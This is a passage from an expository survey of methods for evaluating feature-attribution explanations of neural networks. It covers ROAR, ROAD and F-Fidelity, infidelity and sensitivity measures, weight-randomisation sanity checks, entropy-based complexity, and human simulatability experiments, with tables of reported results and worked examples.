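In ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), the evaluator computes an attribution for every image in the training and test sets and replaces the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of pixels with the average colour. The evaluator then trains a new network from scratch on the altered images. The lower its accuracy on the altered test set, the better the explanation, because the removed pixels must have carried information that the network could not learn from the remaining pixels.

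Hooker and colleagues ran this on ImageNet, Birdsnap (photographs of birds) and Food-101 (photographs of dishes), training five networks for every combination of method, dataset and percentage. They included two controls that ignore the model: random importance, and a Sobel filter, which simply detects edges. With 90% of the pixels removed, the accuracies were:

| Ranking used | Birdsnap | Food-101 | ImageNet |
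|---|---|---|---|
| No pixels removed | 66.65% | 84.54% | 76.68% |
| Random control | 38.12% | 68.37% | 63.53% |
| Sobel filter | 44.33% | 69.58% | 65.94% |
| Gradients | 56.08% | 78.36% | 66.75% |
| Integrated gradients | 60.30% | 80.87% | 68.20% |
| Guided backpropagation | 59.76% | 75.69% | 70.38% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared on gradients | 12.40% | 8.34% | 11.09% |
| VarGrad on gradients | 9.23% | 15.69% | 10.41% |

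Gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation (a version of gradients that blocks negative signals) all did worse than the random control at nearly every percentage of features removed. The exception was guided backpropagation at 10%, which did slightly better than the control on all three datasets.

SmoothGrad, which averages the attributions for 15 noisy copies of an image, did not help. On Food-101, removing the 90% of pixels ranked highest by SmoothGrad gradients left accuracy at 83.14%, almost the same as with intact images. SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares the attributions before averaging them, and VarGrad, which takes their variance, did far better than all the other methods.

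Part of the failure came from how the attributions were ranked. A pixel with a large negative attribution may matter a lot, but ranking from highest to lowest puts it at the bottom. Squaring removes the sign, and squaring alone brought the three basic methods from below the random control to slightly above it. The rest of the improvement remained unexplained, though Hooker and colleagues noticed that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad tended to remove whole objects, while the other methods removed scattered pixels.

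They also tried the opposite test, keeping the top-ranked pixels and removing the rest. It hardly distinguished between the methods, which suggests that finding enough pixels for a correct answer is much easier than finding all the pixels that matter.

### Objections to ROAR

ROAR scores explanations using networks other than the one explained. *GANMEX* (2020) describes the result as more an indicator of how well a method finds the dataset's key features. Those features can differ from the ones the explained network uses, as with the horse classifier that relied on a source tag. If an evaluator removes the tag from every photograph and trains a new network, the new network can learn to recognise horses by their shape, and its accuracy may hardly drop. ROAR would then give a poor score to a heatmap that correctly highlights the tag.

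Hooker and colleagues acknowledged that accuracy may not fall until every copy of redundant information is removed. They therefore removed different percentages of the pixels and looked for a sudden drop in accuracy. Such a drop would show that redundancy exists, but not which of the redundant features the original model had used.

Retraining also takes a lot of computation. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) compared eight methods at five percentages with three training runs each, which required training 120 networks. Training that many on ImageNet was impractical, so the comparison used CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny images in ten classes. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) restricted its ROAR test to CIFAR-10 for the same reason.

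The pattern of removed pixels can also reveal the correct answer. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical task in which the classifier must decide whether an object is on the left or the right of the picture. A good explanation highlights the object, so the evaluator blanks it out. The retrained network can then use the position of the blank patch to classify every picture correctly. Because accuracy doesn't fall, the explanation gets a bad score even though it is good.

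They described the problem in terms of mutual information, $I(A;B)$, which is how much knowing $A$ reduces uncertainty about $B$. If $x'$ is the altered image, $C$ the class and $M$ the mask of removed pixels, then

$$I(x';C) = I(C;x' \mid M) + I(C;M) - I(C;M \mid x').$$

The left side determines how accurate a retrained network can be. The evaluator wants to measure only the first term on the right, which is the information in the remaining pixels. The second term is the information the mask reveals about the class. The third is the information the mask would add once the altered image is known, and it offsets the second. When the removed pixels all have the same colour, the mask is visible in the altered image, so the third term is zero and the second is not offset.

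The leak was large. On CIFAR-10, Rong and colleagues trained a network to predict the class from the masks alone. Its accuracy reached almost 80% for one method, compared with 85% for a network that saw the full images. This also casts doubt on ROAR's comparison with random importance. A random mask contains no information about the class, so the leak worsens the scores of all the real explanations without affecting the random control. This may be why some methods did worse than random.

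### ROAD

Rong and colleagues made the removed pixels harder to spot. Their method, ROAD (RemOve And Debias), replaces each one with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, plus a little noise. The four direct neighbours each have a weight of 1/6, and the four diagonal ones 1/12. Where neighbouring pixels are missing too, ROAD solves the averaging equations for all of them together.

One study tested whether filling removed pixels with averages of their neighbours made the results more consistent. An evaluator can also remove the least relevant pixels first, in which case a good explanation should keep the accuracy high. With a flat colour and retraining, the two orders gave unrelated rankings of eight attribution methods, with a rank correlation of −0.01. (A rank correlation of 1 means identical rankings and −1 means reversed ones.) With neighbour averages, the correlation was 0.61.

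Retraining also made much less difference to the rankings. The correlation between rankings with and without it rose from 0.15 to 0.84 in most-relevant-first order and from 0.09 to 0.94 in least-relevant-first order. Rong and colleagues concluded that evaluators could skip retraining, which cut the time needed to evaluate one method from 3,903 seconds to 33. Without retraining, evaluators are again testing the original model, so the objection about testing a different one no longer applies.

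The new replacement values changed which methods ranked highest. When pixels were removed in most-relevant-first order and replaced with a flat colour, the SmoothGrad version of integrated gradients came last of four versions, consistent with its poor results in ROAR. When they were replaced with neighbour averages, it came first, ahead of the SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad versions that had done well in ROAR.

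Greater consistency does not prove that the new ranking is right, since two tests can share a bias. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found one that affects both ROAR and ROAD. They altered finished heatmaps without using the model or the data, which can't add information about the model, but the ROAR score often improved. The cause was a bias toward blurry masks, and it appeared on three image datasets. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* had already reported an example, in which smoothing one method's heatmaps raised its ROAR result to the level of the two leading methods. This bias may also explain part of the advantage of methods that remove whole objects.

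### F-Fidelity

In *F-Fidelity*, Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024) returned to preparing the model for missing features, but without using the explanations. They fine-tune a copy of the model on inputs with a random selection of features removed, usually up to 10%. Because the selection is random, the pattern of removed features can't leak the class, and the same copy can be used to test every explanation.

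To test the features that an explanation ranks highest, F-Fidelity removes a random half of them, up to the same limit of 10% of the whole input. In an image of 1,000 pixels, it tests the top 100 by removing a random 50 of them, and the top 500 by removing only 100, because half would exceed the limit. It repeats this 50 times with different random choices and records the average loss of accuracy. It computes a second score by applying the same procedure to the features outside the explanation, where the loss should be small.

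To test F-Fidelity, Zheng and colleagues needed explanations whose correct order they knew in advance, so they took the output of an established method and replaced increasing shares of it with random noise, for example from 0% to 100% in steps of 20%. A sound measure should rank these versions from least to most noise. They compared F-Fidelity with plain removal, with ROAR, and with R-Fidelity, an earlier measure that also removes random parts of the explanation but does not change the model. In the table below, 1 means that the measure recovered the correct order when removing top-ranked features, and −1 means it reversed the order.

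| Data, model and original explanation | Plain removal | ROAR | R-Fidelity | F-Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ResNet, SmoothGrad-Squared | 0.68 | 0.66 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet, Grad-CAM | −0.81 | −0.99 | −0.20 | 0.60 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet, LayerCAM | −0.77 | −0.98 | −0.26 | 0.26 |
| Tiny ImageNet, ResNet, Grad-CAM | 0.97 | −0.63 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| PAM, recurrent network, integrated gradients | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
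| PAM, convolutional network, integrated gradients | −0.78 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Boiler, recurrent network, integrated gradients | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The first four rows are image datasets. LayerCAM is related to Grad-CAM. On two of the CIFAR-100 rows, plain removal and ROAR almost always ranked noise above the original explanation. F-Fidelity was the only measure with a correlation in the right direction, but at 0.26 it was weak.

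PAM and Boiler are time-series datasets, the first containing recordings of human activities from 17 sensors and the second containing readings for detecting mechanical faults. All four measures ranked the explanations of PAM's recurrent network perfectly, but plain removal failed on the convolutional one. On Boiler's recurrent network, the measures differed when they removed features from outside the explanation, with correlations of 0.22 for plain removal, 0.36 for ROAR, 0.53 for R-Fidelity and 0.86 for F-Fidelity. In most other cases, R-Fidelity did about as well as F-Fidelity. Much of the improvement over plain removal therefore seems to come from removing fewer features at random, and the extra training matters only for some models.

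On two text datasets, plain removal already ranked the explanations almost perfectly. Zheng and colleagues link this to how accurate the models remain when input is missing. Removing a random 10% of the input lowered the accuracy of a recurrent network for film reviews from 82.45% to 79.82%, but lowered that of the CIFAR-100 ResNet from 73.23% to 41.81%. After the extra training, the ResNet's accuracy on the damaged images was 72.97%. Zheng and colleagues recommend first checking how much random removal lowers a model's accuracy, and using plain removal if the drop is small.

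F-Fidelity can also indicate how many features matter. Suppose that 25% of an image's pixels matter equally and that the explanation ranks them all at the top. As the evaluator tests larger sets of top-ranked pixels, the loss of accuracy grows until the set reaches the size at which the 10% limit applies. Once the set exceeds 25% of the image, useless pixels take up part of the 10%, and the loss shrinks. The set size at which the loss begins to shrink therefore gives the size of the important region. Zheng and colleagues proved this under idealised assumptions and confirmed it approximately on images of coloured digits, where they controlled how much of the picture the digit filled.

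The check with added noise assumes that the original explanation is better than noise, but for time series and text the original came from integrated gradients, which had done worse than the random control in ROAR's image tests. The check also tests for only one kind of error. A measure could detect random noise perfectly and still give better scores for needless blurring, as ROAR does. The comparison also left out ROAD, the alternative that needs less computation. Evaluating two explanations on Tiny ImageNet took 4,026 seconds with F-Fidelity and 7,378 with ROAR, and most of F-Fidelity's time went into the one-off training.

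The objection that the test scores a different model also applies to F-Fidelity. For the CIFAR-100 ResNet the change seems slight, since accuracy on intact images was 73.23% for the original and 73.10% for the copy. On Boiler, the extra training raised the convolutional network's accuracy from 82.22% to 86.39% and lowered the recurrent network's from 80.14% to 77.22%. Those copies must disagree with the originals on at least about 4% and 3% of the test series, respectively, so an explanation that is faithful to the original may be less faithful to the copy.

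## Checking attribution values and their stability, 2018 to 2020

Removing features in ranked order tests only the ranking, so attributions of $(3, 1, 1)$, $(3, 2, 2)$ and $(100, 1, 1)$ all received the same score for $f = 3x_1 + 2x_2x_3$. From 2018, researchers introduced measures that also depend on the sizes of the attributions, and began to measure stability, which removal tests do not cover.

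### Correlating attributions with score changes

In *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) removed features, recorded how far the probability of the predicted class dropped, and computed the correlation between these drops and the attributions. This correlation, known as the faithfulness estimate, equals 1 if the drops increase linearly with the attributions.

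Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola used the test on a network of their own design, which calculates a coefficient for each feature of each input, multiplies the feature by it and adds up the results. The coefficients serve as the explanation. Setting one to zero removes its feature without a replacement value, so they considered the test more reliable for their network than for an ordinary image classifier. The test is also easier to pass, because the term that is removed is part of the explanation.

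Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, removed several features at once. If $\Phi_i$ is the attribution of feature $i$, and $x_{[S]}$ is the input with the features in the set $S$ replaced, their faithfulness correlation is

$$\mu_F = \underset{S}{\text{corr}}\left(\sum_{i \in S} \Phi_i,\; f(x) - f(x_{[S]})\right),$$

where $S$ runs over randomly chosen sets of a fixed size.

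A correlation depends on the sizes of the attributions as well as their order. If removing three features one at a time lowers the score by 3, 2 and 1, attributions of $(3, 2, 1)$ have a correlation of 1 and attributions of $(10, 2, 1)$ only 0.91. Multiplying every attribution by the same positive number, or adding the same number to each, does not change the correlation. For $f = 3x_1 + 2x_2x_3$, all three attributions above have a correlation of exactly 1, whether the evaluator removes features one at a time or in pairs.

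Bhatt and colleagues compared six methods on a network that predicts sepsis from hospital records (the MIMIC dataset). They varied the number of features removed and the replacement value:

| Method | 10 features, zero | 10 features, mean | 20 features, zero | 20 features, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.31 | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.47 |
| Shapley sampling | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| Gradients | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.63 |
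| Gradients times input | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.59 | 0.43 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.66 | 0.51 | 0.68 | 0.51 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.84 | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.45 |

DeepLIFT passes differences from a reference input backwards through the network, and Shapley sampling estimates Shapley values from random orders of the features. A different method came first in each column. With 20 features removed, gradients went from last place to first when the replacement value changed from zero to the mean. SHAP scored 0.31 in the first column and Shapley sampling scored 0.59, although both approximate the same kind of quantity.

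### Infidelity

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, replaced the correlation with a squared error, which does penalise attributions of the wrong size. Let $I$ be a random perturbation, written as the list of amounts subtracted from the features. The infidelity of an attribution $\Phi$ is

$$\text{INFD}(\Phi, f, x) = \mathbb{E}_{I}\left[\left(I^\top \Phi - \bigl(f(x) - f(x - I)\bigr)\right)^2\right].$$

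The product $I^\top \Phi$ is the drop in the score one would expect from the attributions, and $f(x) - f(x - I)$ is the actual drop. Infidelity is the average squared difference between them, so lower is better.

For $f = 3x_1 + 2x_2x_3$ at $(1, 1, 1)$, with removed features set to 0, the drops are:

| Features removed | Actual drop | Expected from $(3, 1, 1)$ | Expected from $(3, 2, 2)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
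| $x_1$ | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| $x_2$ | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| $x_3$ | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| $x_1, x_2$ | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| $x_1, x_3$ | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| $x_2, x_3$ | 2 | 2 | 4 |

If the evaluator removes one feature at a time, $(3, 1, 1)$ has an infidelity of $(0 + 1 + 1)/3 = 2/3$ and $(3, 2, 2)$ has an infidelity of 0. If the evaluator removes pairs, $(3, 1, 1)$ still has an infidelity of $2/3$, but $(3, 2, 2)$ has one of $(0 + 0 + 4)/3 = 4/3$, so changing only the perturbation reverses the ranking.

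Averaged over all six removals, the two attributions tie with an infidelity of $2/3$. Adding the removal of all three features breaks the tie in favour of $(3, 1, 1)$, because its values add up to the full drop of 5, while the other attribution's values add up to 7. For pair removals alone, the best attribution is $(4, 1, 1)$, which has an infidelity of 0 even though $x_1$ contributes exactly 3 to the output.

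Yeh and colleagues proved that several established methods are each optimal for some perturbation. The gradient has the lowest infidelity for tiny changes to single features, occlusion for the removal of single features, and Shapley values for removals weighted in a particular way by the number of features. The evaluator's choice of perturbation therefore largely determines which method scores best. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) treats the choice of altered inputs and the choice between an average and a correlation as separate parts of a fidelity measure, and measures that differ in either part can disagree.

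The theory also yields new explanations, because for any chosen perturbation one can solve for the attribution with the lowest infidelity. For images, Yeh and colleagues removed random squares, reasoning that scattered pixels add little information to what their neighbours carry. Their method, Square, had an infidelity of 2.27 on CIFAR-10, compared with 5.78 for SHAP and about 16 for gradients and integrated gradients. Square was bound to score best because it minimises infidelity directly. Yeh and colleagues also multiplied each explanation by the constant that gave it the lowest infidelity before comparing them, so errors in overall scale did not affect the results.

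They checked infidelity against human judgment as well. They made pictures with a bird or frog in one half and a caption in the other, and trained one model to rely on the animal and another to rely on the caption. Sixteen people saw explanations and had to tell which half the model used:

| Explanation | Infidelity | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients | 0.55 | 47% |
| Gradients with SmoothGrad | 0.38 | 50% |
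| Integrated gradients | 0.35 | 53% |
| Lowest-infidelity explanation | 0.00 | 88% |

The methods rank in the same order in both columns, but only one of the four explanations clearly helped, since guessing would give 50%. Yeh and colleagues built that explanation using perturbations that removed the left or right half of the picture, and the participants had to distinguish between those same halves.

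### Stability under small input changes

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, compared the change in an explanation with the change in the input. Their local Lipschitz estimate is the largest such ratio among inputs within a distance $\epsilon$ of $x$:

$$\hat{L}(x) = \max_{\lVert x' - x \rVert \le \epsilon} \frac{\lVert \Phi(x) - \Phi(x') \rVert}{\lVert x - x' \rVert}.$$

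Maximum sensitivity, which Yeh and colleagues proposed, leaves out the division:

$$\text{SENS}_{\max}(x) = \max_{\lVert x' - x \rVert \le r} \lVert \Phi(x') - \Phi(x) \rVert.$$

Bhatt and colleagues added average sensitivity, which replaces the maximum with the mean over the neighbours. Higher values mean less stability on all three measures.

The earlier example of a score that levels off, $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1 - x)$, shows how the measures differ. Its gradient is 1 below $x = 1$ and 0 above it. With neighbours spread evenly up to a distance of 0.1, the gradient explanation scores:

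| Input | Lipschitz estimate | Maximum sensitivity | Average sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x = 0.95$ | 20 | 1 | 0.25 |
| $x = 0.999$ | 1,000 | 1 | 0.495 |

The explanation jumps by 1 in both cases, but the Lipschitz estimate grows without limit as the input approaches the bend. Many neural networks consist of flat pieces joined at such bends. Yeh and colleagues preferred maximum sensitivity because it stays finite as long as the attributions do, and an evaluator can estimate it by sampling nearby inputs.

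Tiny changes make no sense for categorical data, so for COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola took the maximum over other examples in the test set. They also pointed out that no single value of the estimate is ideal, so it is mainly useful for comparing methods.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola tested LIME, SHAP, gradients, gradients times input, integrated gradients, LRP and occlusion. For each input, they searched within a distance of 0.1 for the neighbour with the largest ratio of change in explanation to change in input. On handwritten digits, small perturbations strongly changed the explanations from all seven methods, and LIME's changed most. In one photograph of a bull mastiff, the search found an almost invisible change that moved the network's probability for the breed only from 0.7308 to 0.7307 but made the gradient heatmap look very different. Their paper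 on self-explaining networks gave a similar example, in which adding noise to a digit changed the predicted probability by at most 0.0001 but visibly changed the explanations.

The search tried up to 200 neighbours for most methods but only 40 for LIME and SHAP, which are slower. The smaller search may have missed the worst neighbour and so understated how unstable these two methods are.

The self-explaining network was much more stable than the other methods, because its training penalized coefficients that change quickly from one input to the next. On handwritten digits, this penalty reduced accuracy only slightly, from 99.11% without it to 98.7% at its strongest. Only people who can train the model themselves can use this method.

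### Stability across repeated runs

An explanation can also change when the input stays the same. *Statistical stability indices for LIME* (2020) defines this kind of stability as statistically equal explanations from repeated calls under the same conditions. LIME often lacks it because of its random sampling. *S-LIME* (2021) ran LIME 100 times on one case from a breast cancer dataset, asking for the top five features each time, and found that only three features appeared consistently.

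*BayLIME* (2020) measures agreement between runs with Kendall's $W$, which is 1 if all runs rank the features identically and 0 if there is no agreement. If two runs agree on the most important of three features but swap the other two, $W$ is 0.75. Since $W$ uses only ranks, *BayLIME* also measures how much each feature's attribution varies between runs.

Stability across repeated runs is independent of stability across similar inputs. Gradients involve no random sampling, so they are identical on every run, yet they changed completely for the bull mastiff. The Lipschitz estimate can mix the two kinds of stability. If LIME's output varies by 0.05 between runs and the evaluator compares inputs 0.01 apart, the ratio will be about 5 even if the change of input has no effect.

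Taking more samples makes LIME more stable, but each sample requires another query to the model, and it is hard to know in advance how many are enough. *OptiLIME* (2020) describes a variant that avoids random samples by using only the training examples. This variant is stable but can approximate the model poorly where there are few training examples. Researchers later adapted stability measures to explanations of event logs, which record the steps of a process.

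### Pairing stability with fidelity

Yeh and colleagues acknowledged that a constant explanation has a sensitivity of zero even though it is useless. No stability score can detect this problem, though a fidelity score usually will. In the example above, attributions of $(0, 0, 0)$ for every input would be perfectly stable, but their infidelity would be $17/3$ for single removals and 18 for pairs.

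Real methods can also have high stability and low fidelity. On the sepsis network, SHAP had the lowest maximum sensitivity of the six methods (0.006) and DeepLIFT the highest (0.135). With ten features set to zero, SHAP also had the lowest faithfulness correlation and DeepLIFT the highest. *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models* (2021) compared three methods on models simple enough for the correct attributions to be known, and found that LIME was the least robust and the most accurate.

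Stability and fidelity do not have to conflict, however. Yeh and colleagues applied SmoothGrad's averaging over noisy copies to three methods on three image datasets. These are some of the results, averaged over 50 images:

| Dataset and method | Maximum sensitivity, before / after | Infidelity, before / after |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, gradients | 0.56 / 0.28 | 2.38 / 1.89 |
| MNIST, integrated gradients | 0.47 / 0.26 | 1.88 / 1.72 |
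| CIFAR-10, gradients | 1.15 / 1.15 | 15.99 / 13.94 |
| CIFAR-10, integrated gradients | 1.08 / 0.90 | 16.03 / 15.90 |
| ImageNet, gradients | 1.16 / 0.59 | 0.25 / 0.24 |
| ImageNet, guided backpropagation | 1.09 / 0.41 | 0.15 / 0.15 |

Smoothing improved every score in the table except two, which stayed the same. On ImageNet, it cut sensitivity by roughly half or more, while infidelity barely changed. Square had the lowest infidelity on ImageNet (0.04) but the highest sensitivity (1.33).

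Yeh and colleagues explained the improvement with a function of two numbers, $a$ and $b$, that rises like a staircase. On some steps only $a$ affects the output, and on the next ones only $b$ does. At $(20, 11.9)$ the gradient is $(1, 0)$, so $b$ seems irrelevant, but raising $b$ to 15.9 increases the output from 16 to 18. Averaged over many steps, the gradient is close to $(0.5, 0.5)$, which correctly implies an increase of $0.5 \times 4 = 2$. This smoothed gradient is more stable and describes large changes better, although the original gradient is exactly right for tiny changes.

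Yeh and colleagues also proved that an explanation much more sensitive than its model must have high infidelity somewhere nearby. If the expected drop changes a lot between two similar inputs but the actual drop hardly changes, the two drops cannot match at both inputs. This justifies reducing instability that exceeds the model's own, but not smoothing without limit. When they widened the noise on MNIST from a radius of 0.1 to 2.0, sensitivity kept falling, but infidelity fell at first and then rose, so tuning the noise by stability alone would make the radius too large.

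Bhatt and colleagues took a related approach, explaining each case by a weighted average of the SHAP explanations of its nearest neighbours. This reduced average sensitivity on the sepsis data from 0.47 to 0.31. They reported the new method's sensitivity and complexity but not its faithfulness, so the reduction could reflect a move towards the constant explanation.

### Models that change sharply

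The model partly determines how stable a faithful explanation can be. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves that SmoothGrad's Lipschitz constant is at most the model's largest gradient divided by $2\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the width of the noise, so the guarantee is weaker for steeper models. *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions* (2022) gives a similar bound for SHAP. A poor stability score may therefore be due more to the model than to the explainer.

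Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola thought that how stable an explanation should be depends on what the explanation is for. Someone debugging a model may want to see every influence on its output, including background noise that matters for one image but not the next. To learn about the subject the model was trained on, a person needs the influences that persist across similar inputs, so the explanation may have to be more stable than the model.

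Evaluators can partly avoid the problem by comparing only inputs that the model treats alike. Bhatt and colleagues counted only neighbours with the same output. Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, argued that this is not enough, because a network can reach the same class through different internal steps. They divided the relative change in the explanation by the change in the input, in the network's internal values or in its output scores. For output scores $h$, the measure is

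$$\text{ROS}(x) = \max_{x'} \frac{\left\lVert \bigl(\Phi(x) - \Phi(x')\bigr) / \Phi(x) \right\rVert}{\max\bigl(\lVert h(x) - h(x') \rVert,\; \epsilon_{\min}\bigr)},$$

where $x'$ runs over neighbours with the same predicted class and $\epsilon_{\min}$ prevents division by zero. A large change in the explanation counts for less if the model's scores also changed a lot.

Agarwal and colleagues compared methods on three tabular datasets, using 100 test cases with 50 perturbations each and a random control. No method was completely stable. SmoothGrad was the most stable relative to internal values and outputs, by an average of 12.7%. The measure exaggerates changes in small attributions because it divides each change by the attribution itself. A change from 0.001 to 0.002 counts as 100%, although no reader would notice it.

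Similar outputs do not guarantee similar local behaviour either. On the staircase function, $(20, 11.9)$ and $(20, 12.1)$ have outputs of 16 and 16.1, but the output depends locally only on $a$ at one point and only on $b$ at the other, so the gradient changes completely. The bull mastiff's heatmap might have changed for the same reason, in which case it accurately showed the network's gradient at that exact image but was of little use for understanding anything beyond it.

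### Randomising the model's weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers and compared the heatmaps before and after. Randomizing the weights destroys what the network has learned, so the heatmaps should change. A constant explanation fails this test.

"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" randomised weights cumulatively, starting with the layer nearest the output, and also one layer at a time. One experiment randomised Inception v3, an ImageNet network, in 17 stages. The paper compared heatmaps by rank correlation and by two measures of visual similarity. The heatmaps from gradients and Grad-CAM changed, so these methods passed. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, which combines guided backpropagation with Grad-CAM, produced almost the same heatmaps throughout. Their heatmaps also resembled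 the output of an edge detector, which uses no model.

A second test randomised the training labels instead. A network trained on shuffled labels can memorise them but does no better than chance on new images. Its gradient heatmaps differed substantially from those of a network trained on the true labels, while guided backpropagation still highlighted most of the digit.

The result for integrated gradients depended on whether the comparison included the signs of the attributions. With signs, the rank correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. Without signs, it stayed high, and the outline of a bird remained visible after several stages. A pixel that equals its replacement value always gets an attribution of zero. With a black replacement image, the black background around a digit therefore stays blank, and the digit's shape remains visible whatever the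 weights are. Yeh and colleagues found the same pattern after randomising only the last layer of a ResNet-50, with a correlation for integrated gradients of 0.18 with signs and 0.61 without.

Passing this randomization test is weak evidence of fidelity. Binder, Weber and colleagues proved in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) that random noise gets close to the best possible score under a common measure of visual similarity, because two noise patterns have nothing in common. This also raises the scores of noisy gradient heatmaps.

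Failing the randomisation test is not conclusive either. When an evaluator randomises only the upper layers, the lower layers still work as before. If the lower layers do not respond to a patch of plain water, the upper layers cannot respond to it either, so a faithful heatmap should leave the water blank before and after randomisation. Some networks also have connections that skip the randomised layer, so their outputs change little. In an occlusion test that replaced patches with a blurred copy of the image, Binder and colleagues found that guided backpropagation clearly outperformed gradients and integrated gradients. So did several versions of LRP, which five of the six authors had helped to develop. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that the results of the randomisation test depend on the task, and that guided backpropagation passes a modified version of it.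 The randomisation test is most useful for finding methods whose heatmaps do not depend on the model, and much less useful for ranking the other methods.

### Entropy as a measure of complexity

An explanation can be faithful and stable but too complicated to use. Bhatt and colleagues measured this with entropy, which is low when a few features have most of the attribution. They first convert the attributions to shares of the total, ignoring signs:

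$$p_i = \frac{|\Phi_i|}{\sum_j |\Phi_j|}, \qquad \mu_C = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i.$$

The attributions $(3, 1, 1)$ have shares of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 and an entropy of 0.95. The attributions $(3, 2, 2)$ have an entropy of 1.08, close to the maximum of $\ln 3 \approx 1.10$ for three equal shares. The attributions $(5, 0, 0)$ have the lowest possible entropy, 0, but they wrongly imply that $x_2$ and $x_3$ have no effect, so low complexity, like stability, is of little use without fidelity.

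Combining explanations can increase their complexity. Bhatt and colleagues give the example of $(-1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$. Each has an entropy of 0, but their average, $(-0.5, 0.5)$, has the maximum entropy for two features. They therefore wrote programs that search for a combination with lower entropy. For one image of a handwritten 4, the better program reached 3.21, compared with 3.69 for the simplest original explanation. Averaging over neighbouring cases, which had made explanations of the sepsis network more stable, raised their entropy from 2.33 to 2.61.

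Entropy does not depend on where the features are. Moving the highlighted pixels of a heatmap to random positions would leave its entropy unchanged, although most people would find one solid patch easier to take in than hundreds of scattered dots. The maximum entropy also rises with the number of features, so a score of 2 means something different for a table with ten columns than for a photograph. Bhatt and colleagues based the measure on the idea that people cannot process much information at once, but did not test whether people understand low-entropy explanations better.

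## Testing whether people can predict the model, 2016 to 2022

Simulatability tests measure how easy an explanation is to follow by having people try to predict the model's output. Entropy and node counts only estimate this.

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, used "simulatability" for a property of the model itself. Strictly, a model is simulatable if a person can take an input and the model's parameters and work through every calculation in a reasonable time. Lipton concluded that no type of model is interpretable by nature, because a linear model with a huge number of features can be harder to work through than a small neural network. Whether a decision tree is simulatable also depends on whether one counts all its tests or only those a single input passes through. A balanced tree with 1,023 yes-or-no tests is too big to take in, but any one input passes through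 only ten of them.

Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed two tasks for testing explanations as well as models. In forward simulation, participants see an input and an explanation and predict the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, they see an input, the model's output and an explanation, and work out what change to the input would produce a different output. Later experimenters often chose the change themselves and asked participants to predict the new output, which is easier to score.

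*Keeping Parts Honest* (2026), which tests explanations of a bird classifier, scores recognising the bird separately from predicting the model's answer, because a participant can recognise the bird and still fail to predict the model's mistake.

### Working through small models by hand

In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) tested simulatability in Lipton's sense. They recruited 1,000 people online and analysed responses from the 930 who passed an attention check and said they had tried their best. Each participant worked with a decision tree, a logistic regression and a small neural network. The features had no real-world meaning and were given names like "a" and "b", so participants could not use background knowledge.

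Participants received the tree as a flow chart and the other two models as worksheets with a blank for each multiplication and sum. After working out the output for one input, they saw a slightly changed input and had to predict the new output without a fresh worksheet. Guessing would be correct half the time on either question.

| Model | Original input correct | Changed input correct | Both correct |
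|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

On the changed inputs, the result for neural networks was indistinguishable from guessing.

The first column partly tests arithmetic. The logistic regression worksheet spelled out every step, so anyone who followed it correctly would have got the right answer, but 36% of participants did not. The second question is closer to a test of understanding, since participants answered it much faster and apparently did not redo the whole calculation.

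Slack and colleagues also looked for a measure that could replace such experiments, and tried counting the operations a computer performs to process one input. In one of their trees, an input that goes through five tests takes 17 operations, and one that goes through ten takes 32. Participants took longer as the count rose, but their accuracy clearly fell only for decision trees. The neural networks always needed more operations than the logistic regressions, so the experiment can't show whether the number of operations or something else made the networks harder.

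### Transparent models and unnoticed errors

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) asked whether people who can predict a model also use it better. They ran four experiments with 3,800 participants in total and registered their hypotheses in advance. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments using a linear model. The model had either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, and its coefficients were either visible or hidden. The versions gave the same predictions for almost every apartment, so differences in behaviour came from the presentation.

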